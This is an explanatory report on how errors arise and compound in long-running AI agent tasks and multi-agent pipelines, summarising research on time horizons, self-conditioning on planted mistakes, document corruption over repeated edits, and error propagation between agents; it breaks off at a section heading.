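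Agents' reliability has improved less than their accuracy. The researchers define reliability to include consistency, robustness, safety and how well an agent predicts its own failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA they were no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task, so its runs vary more.

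Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs of a two-hour task both succeed 34% of the time, since (0.81² + 0.16²) / 2 = 0.34. The table shows the same figure for a single run of a four-hour task, because when the hazard is constant within a task, two successful two-hour runs are exactly as likely as one successful four-hour run of equally difficult work.

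More generally, if every task has a Weibull hazard with shape *k*, then

chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t* succeeds

The equivalent single run is more than twice as long if the hazard falls (four times at *k* = 0.5) and less than twice as long if it rises (about 1.4 times at *k* = 2). *k* describes each task separately, unlike Hamilton's κ, which describes a curve drawn across many tasks.

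Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the strongest models, most estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the newer of METR's two datasets, the 95% interval included only rising hazards for nine of the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, this held for none of the ten. The result also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length, and on runs of the same task being independent. If a shared technical fault made several runs fail together, for example, the method would tend to show a rising hazard even if there was none.

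Zhao cites an analysis of the same data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that supports the same conclusion. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

### Are early steps harder in a longer task?

Even with repeated runs, *k* shows whether the hazard rises or falls within a task only if the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same content. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. In the report pipeline, it means that an agent extracting figures for 48 companies would do as well on the first 24 as it would if those 24 were the whole job.

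If the longer job made the first 24 harder, success would fall more steeply with length, just as it would if the hazard rose during the work. Zhao proved that final outcomes alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, except in special cases such as longer tasks having *higher* success rates. Otherwise, we need a record of whether each run is still correct partway through.

Zhao collected such records in four experiments and fixed the main tests in advance. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it multiplied the current number by the next entry in one list and added the next entry in the other. A 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Each experiment had 100 tasks, and the model attempted each one eight times at each length.

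| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Extra success on the shared steps in the shorter task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
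| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption, that accuracy on the early steps doesn't depend on how long the task is, failed in all four experiments. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, but only 573 of 800 did when it had 48. In the replication with recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

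Longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause. On Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 values lowered performance by 11.5 percentage points, while asking for more values had little clear effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more values also lowered performance. The longer lists added just 144 tokens to Qwen's prompt, far less text than researchers usually use to study such losses. They also led the model to write longer answers, so the experiments can't show whether the model had trouble finding the right entry or carrying out a longer calculation without mistakes.

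The hazard also rose *within* runs, and this finding doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. If steps 25 to 48 were as safe as steps 1 to 24, the chance of getting all 48 right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was about 50 percentage points lower than that. The test counts a run as failed from its first wrong answer, so the rise was not simply a reaction to earlier wrong answers. The test shows that the hazard rose for some of the tasks, but not necessarily for most.

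Zhao then gave Qwen the correct value after step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. Failure rates returned to the level of a short task. This somewhat supports dividing long work among several agents, but the result depended on handing over a value known to be correct.

The experiments used two small open models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools. They show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but not whether it fails on METR's tasks. Longer software jobs might well begin with more files to read, and then the same problem would arise.

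### From a time horizon to an error rate

Suppose each of the ten stages in the report pipeline would take a person 12 minutes, making the whole report a two-hour task. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time, and by the product rule, that implies 93% accuracy per stage. This figure would be the true accuracy only if all reports were equally hard, no stage repaired an error, and early stages went as well in a long report as in a short one. METR scores the finished work, so a run in which the agent made five mistakes and later fixed them counts the same as a flawless run.

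Minutes of human work are also a poor substitute for steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also excludes long jobs that divide into independent pieces. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, but the product rule would still fully apply to an agent that had to get all 1,000 right.

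A 50% horizon is most useful for comparing models and for predicting success on similar tasks of about that length. For much shorter or longer tasks, the prediction depends on the assumed curve. In the example with easy and hard tasks, treating the horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes as a half-life would predict 5% success on eight-hour tasks, but the true figure is 22%. Horizons for higher success rates are just as sensitive to assumptions. Zhao reports that when Jonas Moss allowed for tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

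The gap may be even wider on everyday work. According to Faisal, Ramez Naam used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons of about nine and 16 minutes on real tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

Benchmarks that already repeat their runs could measure errors per step with little extra effort. As Zhao suggests, their designers would need to build long tasks that begin with the same steps as short ones and record at fixed points whether each run is still correct.

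## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

Mistakes tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined models' written reasoning step by step and found errors in 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong step, compared with 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one. This doesn't prove the first mistake caused the second, because a hard problem could produce both. A better test is to plant mistakes in the model's history while keeping the task the same.

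As in imitation learning, such an effect would not change the chance of a flawless run, but it would make failed runs worse. Suppose the error rate in the ten-stage pipeline rises from 5% to 15% after any stage makes an error. The faulty reports would then contain 1.7 new errors on average instead of 1.2, so later stages would have more to repair.

### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In the main experiment, the model had to give the new total without writing out any working.

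All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This measure doesn't count errors carried over from earlier totals, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

The history gets longer with every turn and accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of a long context (the text that a model reads before it answers). Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and this extra loss is called self-conditioning.

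Sinha and colleagues suggest that one mistake makes the next more likely because of how language models learn. Much of their training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a history full of errors is most likely to continue with another error. The same tendency helps a model pick up a new task from a few correct examples.

### Do larger models or reasoning help?

Larger models stayed accurate over much longer tasks. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose, so increasing model size alone did not eliminate self-conditioning.

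Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. One possible reason is that this training rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that the models worked on each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps did not remove the effect.

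Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies that require no training:

- **Checking earlier work.** They told models to recheck the previous total before each addition. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself.
- **Shortening the history.** They showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept going without a mistake.

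A short history works well here because the model needs only the last total and the word list. But in the report pipeline, the drafting agent may need a definition that the planning agent chose nine stages earlier, and deleting it would cause new errors.

The running sum is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household game ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a failed action may be influenced by its first attempt or may not know anything better to try.

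### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the running-sum test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest experiment is in *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It inserted wrong answers that the model had supposedly given earlier, then asked the question again. This lowered accuracy on geometry problems by an average of 37%.

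Small open models often copied the planted answer. On a multiple-choice science test, after ten planted errors, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong choices matched the planted one, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. Nam and colleagues picked the planted errors at random, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they would have made anyway.

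Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also fell, even though it is a reasoning model, so reasoning does not always prevent a drop in accuracy. The two tests differ, though, because the running sum requires a new calculation each turn, while Nam and colleagues repeated the same question, which let the model copy an earlier answer.

Training can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues' method, like DAgger, trains a model on situations that follow a mistake. Small models trained this way were 43% more accurate after planted errors of this kind than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not reliably get better at correcting their own wrong answers over several attempts.

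Errors can also spread within a single piece of reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes them as trees, in which one wrong value leads to several others. Correcting a later value leaves the original error in place to cause more. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

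Long chains of dependent steps can succeed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic code through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. Most of the completed runs gave exactly the right result. By the product rule, that requires at least 99.6% accuracy per call.

Even so, much stronger models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step scenes was about a fifth of its score on short ones, but the drop was much smaller when the model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The test doesn't show how much of the drop comes from self-conditioning.

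### Damage that builds up in a document

Agents also leave errors in files, where they can outlast the conversation. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft test with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Every edit in the test has an inverse. For example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into a single list in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers need no answer key. A program scores the result by comparing its meaning with the original's. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect it.

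Ten of these round trips make 20 edits. The model makes each edit in a new session, where it sees the current files but not its earlier conversation, so self-conditioning on a chat history can't explain the results.

The table gives the scores of the five strongest models, where 100 means the document is intact. The last column is what the score would have been after 20 edits if every round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first.

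| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 44 |

These models lost between 19% and 34% of the content, while the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. The losses accumulated but did not speed up. In longer tests, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 after 100 edits, and its losses slowed but never stopped.

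DELEGATE-52 therefore provides no evidence that a damaged document makes the next edit more likely to go wrong. It doesn't rule this out, because a model can't lose the same passage twice and the most fragile documents probably fail first. In the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs lost at least ten points. Among runs that had avoided such a loss for 14 edits, about 2% had one in each later round trip. As with METR's tasks, a mixture of easy and hard cases can produce this decline.

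The averages also make the damage look more gradual than it was. Round trips that lost at least ten points caused more than 80% of the total damage for every model. By the twentieth edit, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such round trip. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, and readers are probably less likely to notice alterations.

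Some conditions had little effect at first but a large one later. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Short tests could also hide differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but 48 and 64, respectively, after 20.

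### What DELEGATE-52 leaves out

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. The benchmark measures whether content is preserved and doesn't test whether users get what they need. The average loss on Python code was less than 1%, so the overall figures don't apply to every kind of work.

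When the researchers also gave four models basic tools for editing files and running code, scores fell by an average of 6 points. Microsoft warns that this simple set-up does not represent commercial products, which can add checks and tools built for a particular job. The models are also no longer the newest. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4 over 16 months, so current models may well do less damage.

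### Inherited errors in long analyses

In LongDS-Bench, a test of long data-analysis sessions by Xu and colleagues, the conversation and the code environment carry over from one request to the next. Sessions average about 33 requests, and the user often changes an assumption temporarily or goes back to an earlier one. In the 24th request of one session about Netflix, the user asks for scores as they stood at the 12th request, before the user introduced a penalty.

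Average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. Cascade errors explain part of the drop, but some requests are harder in themselves. Accuracy was lower when a request depended on more earlier results or required the agent to restore an old assumption.

The agents also took about four fewer steps per request by the end of the session. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents increasingly relied on results they already had and checked them less. This would let errors spread even if the agents were no more likely to make new ones.

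### Do long runs spiral out of control?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The average success rate was 76% on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes and 52% on tasks that would take two hours or more.

They argue that success fell faster than the product rule predicts because agents persist in their mistakes. For Qwen3 30B, they predicted 33% success on long tasks and observed 22%. The prediction assumed that long tasks had four times as many steps as short ones, but by the study's time limits, the long tasks would take a person at least six times as long. With six times as many steps, the product rule predicts 19%, so the observed 22% is not evidence that agents persist in their mistakes.

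Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent starts looping or contradicting itself. They used entropy, a measure of variety, to detect sudden disorder in the agent's last five tool calls. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although both were among the most successful models. The researchers attribute this to strong models trying more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in a meltdown.

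The way disorder is measured suggests a simpler explanation. At the chosen threshold, five calls count as disordered only if they include at least four different tools. An agent that called the same tool over and over would have an entropy of zero. The method may therefore be detecting varied tool use, which is often sensible in a long task, and missing the loops.

The study's results on memory are clearer. Some agents had a notepad, and everything they wrote there appeared in the prompt at every later step. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, the notepad improved none of the ten models' scores. Khanal and colleagues classed six models as worse off and four as unaffected, though some of the losses were tiny. The largest was for Kimi K2.5, whose score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means the agent completed every part of the task.

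They blame the overhead of taking notes, because each note uses up a step and makes every later prompt longer. A notepad could also keep a mistake in those prompts, but the results don't separate the two effects.

### When does a fresh start help?

A fresh context is most useful when the error exists only in the conversation. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared ways for small models to retry a programming problem. Starting again without seeing the failed program (a blind retry) worked at least as well as trying to repair it, because models that saw their old program often wrote nearly the same one again. Asking a model to explain the failure first made it less likely to copy the program. But with this step, the smallest model scored 6.1 points lower than with a blind retry, and the largest only matched its blind-retry score while writing 2.5 times as much text.

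A new attempt still comes from the same model, with the same weaknesses. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers from two small models without showing them their earlier attempts. Depending on the model and test, between 40.5% and 78% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. In the programming tests, a wrong answer counted as a repeat if it failed with the same test output as an earlier one, so the programs themselves may have differed.

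For long tasks, the new context usually needs a record of earlier work. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes replacing a long history with a summary, on the hypothesis that models reason reliably when the context is short. But a summary can carry a wrong figure into the new context and leave out the steps that would have shown it was wrong. In Zhao's experiment, a fresh start brought the failure rate back down when the model received the *correct* intermediate value.

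In Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, had to number each record in a long list. When Serval added ten to one of the model's earlier numbers, all 20 runs continued from the wrong number, so every later total was wrong even though the model added correctly. When a program supplied the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

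A single correction was much less reliable. In a further test, Serval disrupted the count by putting irrelevant text before each message, and gave one reminder after the first error. Of 15 runs with errors, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it. With a reminder before every message, none of the 20 runs made a counting error. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct answer, and few real systems have such a program.

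A fresh context can't repair an error that is already in a file or database. DELEGATE-52 started a new session for every edit, and the documents still deteriorated. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found that removing a mistake from the record of an agent's actions can make matters worse if the mistake's effects remain.

If the extracting agent in the report pipeline puts the wrong cost figure into a shared spreadsheet, its conversation may still contain the filing with the correct one. But an agent that starts afresh sees only the spreadsheet, with no sign that anything went wrong.

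Clearing the workspace has the opposite drawback. Xu and colleagues reset the code environment once during each session but kept the conversation, from which the agent had to rebuild its results. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly in sessions that had been going badly or moderately well, and fell substantially in those that had been going well. Part of this may be regression to the mean, because the researchers grouped sessions by their scores on those same requests. Even without a reset, unusually low scores would tend to rise on a second attempt and unusually high ones would tend to fall.

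Khanal and colleagues propose resetting an agent's context when it shows signs of trouble and continuing from the last verified checkpoint, but did not test this. In the report pipeline, the checkpoint would have to include the spreadsheet as well as the conversation. If nobody had checked the spreadsheet against the filing, the agent would need to extract the figure again after the reset.

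## What do errors do at the handoff between agents?

Dividing a long job among several agents gives each one a fresh context, but each agent depends on what the others pass on. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven multi-agent frameworks. After reading 150 traces closely, they drew up MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

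| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | An agent repeats finished steps or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | A conversation restarts and the agents lose their progress |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | The system stops too early or approves a wrong result |

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the traces at scale. Its agreement with human experts had a kappa score of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with one another scored 0.88. An earlier version of the study, based on about 200 traces, put the three shares at 42%, 37% and 21%, so the ranking is more stable than the exact figures.

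Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures in multi-agent systems come from their design, not only from weak models. About a third of the failures arose between agents. This is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often handoffs fail or how often a handoff error spoils the final result.

### What labels on whole traces miss

A label shows that a kind of failure occurred somewhere in a trace, but not where the error began or whether it caused the wrong result. In the Boeing example, a labeller might blame the reviewer, who approved the report, even though the error came from the extracting agent.

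*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back from the visible symptom to the original error, a median of five hops. In 85 runs, the error crossed from one part of the system to another. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to a second agent, which acted on it. In 26 runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed.

The number of steps before an error surfaced depended on its type. In one collection of traces, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though there were only ten misread observations. The systems also failed in different ways. In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system, the trace contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. In 20% of the failed runs of another system, CaptainAgent, the manager had given the group the wrong task at the start.

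MAST's categories also reflect the systems they were drawn from, which had a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of MAST's failures, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context.

All 95 traced runs failed, so they can't show how often a later agent corrects an error. Measuring that requires an experiment in which researchers control what the receiving agent sees.

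### A single handoff

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* describes such an experiment. One model drafts an answer, and a second model answers the same question using its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the structure of a database. The researchers compared the second model's answers when the draft was hidden, shown, or shown with its conclusion reversed. They used five sets of questions and tested five models in the second role.

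Correct drafts helped the receiver and wrong drafts hurt it in all 25 combinations. Of the 2,667 questions that a receiver could answer correctly alone, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the draft. In the worst combination, the rate was 32%. Many of the 2,667 questions came with a correct draft, so the rate after a wrong draft must be higher than 11.1%.

The receivers were copying, not just getting confused. In 77 of 82 harmful cases that the researchers examined, the receiver gave exactly the wrong answer in the draft. Several obvious remedies failed:

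- Describing the draft as unverified tool output made no clear difference.
- Telling the receiver to give priority to its own evidence did not reduce the errors.
- Letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft did not protect it from a wrong one.

Drafts from more accurate models did less damage because fewer were wrong, but the wrong ones still misled receivers. Hiding every draft would not solve this, because removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points, while removing wrong ones raised it by 2 to 11 points, depending on the questions. A draft may also omit how unsure its author was, so a guess looks like an established fact.

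### Following an error through a whole system

In a larger system, an error may pass through several agents and reach the final answer by more than one route. Yu and colleagues developed a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to predict the combined effect from measurements of each agent. It has four steps:

1. Run the system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error planted in an input.
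2. Have a language model score, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs.
3. Use many such pairs to estimate two things for each agent: how strongly changes in the source and in earlier agents' outputs alter its input, and how strongly a change in its input alters its output.
4. For a new question, measure the planted error, multiply the estimated responses along each path to the final output, and add up the paths.

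The scores cover factual errors, unsupported claims, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. Each response is recorded as a small table of numbers, because a factual error in an agent's input may lead to an unsupported claim in its output. If agents exchange messages over several rounds, REPA treats each round as a separate set of agents, so every path has an end.

### An example with three agents

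Suppose an extracting agent passes its notes to an analyst agent, which passes an analysis to a writer agent. For simplicity, a single number represents how much each agent's output changes per unit of change in its input: 0.8 for the extractor, 0.5 for the analyst and 0.9 for the writer. All three are below 1, so each agent's output changes less than its input.

If an error changes the extractor's source by 0.5, its notes change by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The analysis then changes by 0.20 and the report by 0.18. The whole chain passes on 0.36 of the original change.

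If the writer also reads the extractor's notes, the error has a second route that bypasses the analyst and contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two routes add up to 1.08, so the report changes slightly more than the source did, even though every agent reduced the change it received.

| Set-up | Sum over the paths | Total response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extractor reads the wrong source | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
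| The writer also reads the extractor's notes | 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Simple chain, but all three agents read the wrong source | 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 | 1.71 |

The example gives every message full weight, which overstates the total when two messages contain the same wrong figure. REPA estimates each message's weight from the paired runs.

REPA predicts how much the content will change, not whether the answer will be wrong. It also predicts no change when the input is clean, so it accounts for errors an agent inherits but not those it introduces. To estimate task success, a developer would still need each agent's own error rate.

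### How good are the predictions?

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents, using questions that require combining facts from several documents. REPA ranked the test conditions by the size of their effect on the final output, and its average rank correlation with the actual order was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted error without information about the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

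REPA was much better at ranking than at predicting exact sizes. Its average error was about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. On questions about photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39, so a developer could trust the predicted order but not the predicted sizes.

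The comparison also favours REPA because REPA used information about where the error entered, while the direct regression combined cases in which one agent saw the error with cases in which many did. Some of REPA's advantage probably comes from that information rather than from modelling each agent.

All the agents ran on three models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen, so the results may not apply to teams that mix models. The scoring is also a weakness, because the model that scored the changes received information about the planted error, along with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. In a separate check, this model's scores agreed well with those of two stronger models on factual errors, but less well on unsupported claims. That check used a different scoring procedure, so it doesn't validate the scores behind the predictions.

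A model used as a judge can even score a correction as an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study in which three agents planned a trip, and found that the judge had counted agents' reports of their teammates' mistakes as the reporting agents' own hallucinations. This flaw would make errors appear to spread most where agents were catching them.

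REPA's measurements can also help locate a fault. The method takes the deterioration in each agent's work, subtracts the part that earlier agents explain, and picks the agent with the largest remainder. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, the method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. The disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

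### One agent's error or everyone's

In the same experiments, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was in the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 when only one agent saw it.

Even the largest Qwen model, which had the highest accuracy on clean inputs in every arrangement, lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the error was in the shared input. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy in one highly connected arrangement dropped from 38% to 8%.

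Shared exposure gives the error more routes to the final answer, as in the last row of the example. It also leaves no agent with a clean copy of the input to compare with the wrong one.

The small loss from localised exposure is therefore a poor guide to how a strict sequence will perform. If only the extracting agent reads the company filing, later agents get the figures only from its notes, so they all work from any wrong number it records. Singh and Pawar's unchecked pipeline, where most of the planted figures survived, is a better guide.

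### Do errors shrink along a chain?

*Hallucination Cascade* reports that errors compound across chained agents. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored them by comparing them with reference facts and using a model's judgement. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the share of claims that are false.

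In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, an amplification factor of 0.64. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84.

These figures don't show that adding agents caused the whole improvement. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the second-stage score in the longer chains must have been about 0.352. Because each stage used a different model, the decline could come from passing the answer between agents, from LLaMA's tendency to score lower, or from both.

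A further test varied the order of the models. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, those ending with DeepSeek scored 0.286 and 0.304, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of last model clearly mattered. But GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 when it wrote last, which suggests that earlier answers also helped, reducing its score by about a fifth.

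The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Preserved as a hallucination | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Overcorrected (a true claim distorted or removed) | 3.4% | 4.1% |
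| Transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Deletion lowers the hallucination score but can also make an answer less useful. In a financial report, for example, a missing cost figure might be as serious as a wrong one. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents damaged or removed true claims.

This experiment's scores combine inherited errors, new errors and corrections, so an amplification factor of 0.64 doesn't mean that each original error became 36% smaller. Unlike REPA, the experiment did not compare each chain with a matched run containing a planted error.

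### When messages circulate

An error passes each agent once in a sequence, but agents in a discussion read one another's messages over many rounds and can encounter the same false claim repeatedly. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this process much as epidemiologists model an infection.

Let *s* be the chance that an agent currently accepts the false claim. In each round, an agent that accepts the claim drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. Each message from an agent that accepts the claim has a probability β of persuading a reader who doesn't. The chance that an agent accepts the claim in the next round is then

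(1 − δ)*s* + (1 − *s*) × (chance that at least one message persuades it)

While few agents accept the claim, its overall prevalence changes by a factor of roughly 1 − δ + βρ per round. The claim spreads if this factor is above 1, which means

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how well connected the agents are. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four others.

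Suppose β is 0.10 and δ is 0.30. With five agents in open discussion, the factor is 1 − 0.30 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.1, so the claim initially gains 10% per round. With a central agent and four others, the factor is 0.9, so the claim fades even though the agents are equally gullible.

For a writer and a reviewer who only exchange drafts, ρ is 1. An error spreads between them if an agent is more likely to adopt it from a message than to drop it unprompted.

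Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They used a random codeword in place of a false claim and counted how many agents repeated it.

| Arrangement | ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | β × ρ | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Central agent with four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
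| All-to-all discussion | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The curves fitted closely, but each fit had two adjustable parameters and only four data points. A meaningless codeword also gives agents nothing to correct, so correction rates near zero are weak evidence of how agents treat false claims. The fitted β varied widely between arrangements, perhaps because an agent reading four messages is less likely to repeat something from any one of them. A developer therefore can't measure β in one arrangement and assume it will be the same in another.

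The threshold doesn't cover a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the formula never predicts growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The chance that an error survives a whole chain is the product of its chances of surviving each handoff, as in REPA. If each handoff passed the error on 92% of the time, it would survive all nine handoffs of the ten-stage pipeline 47% of the time.

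### When do agents reduce errors, and when do they amplify them?

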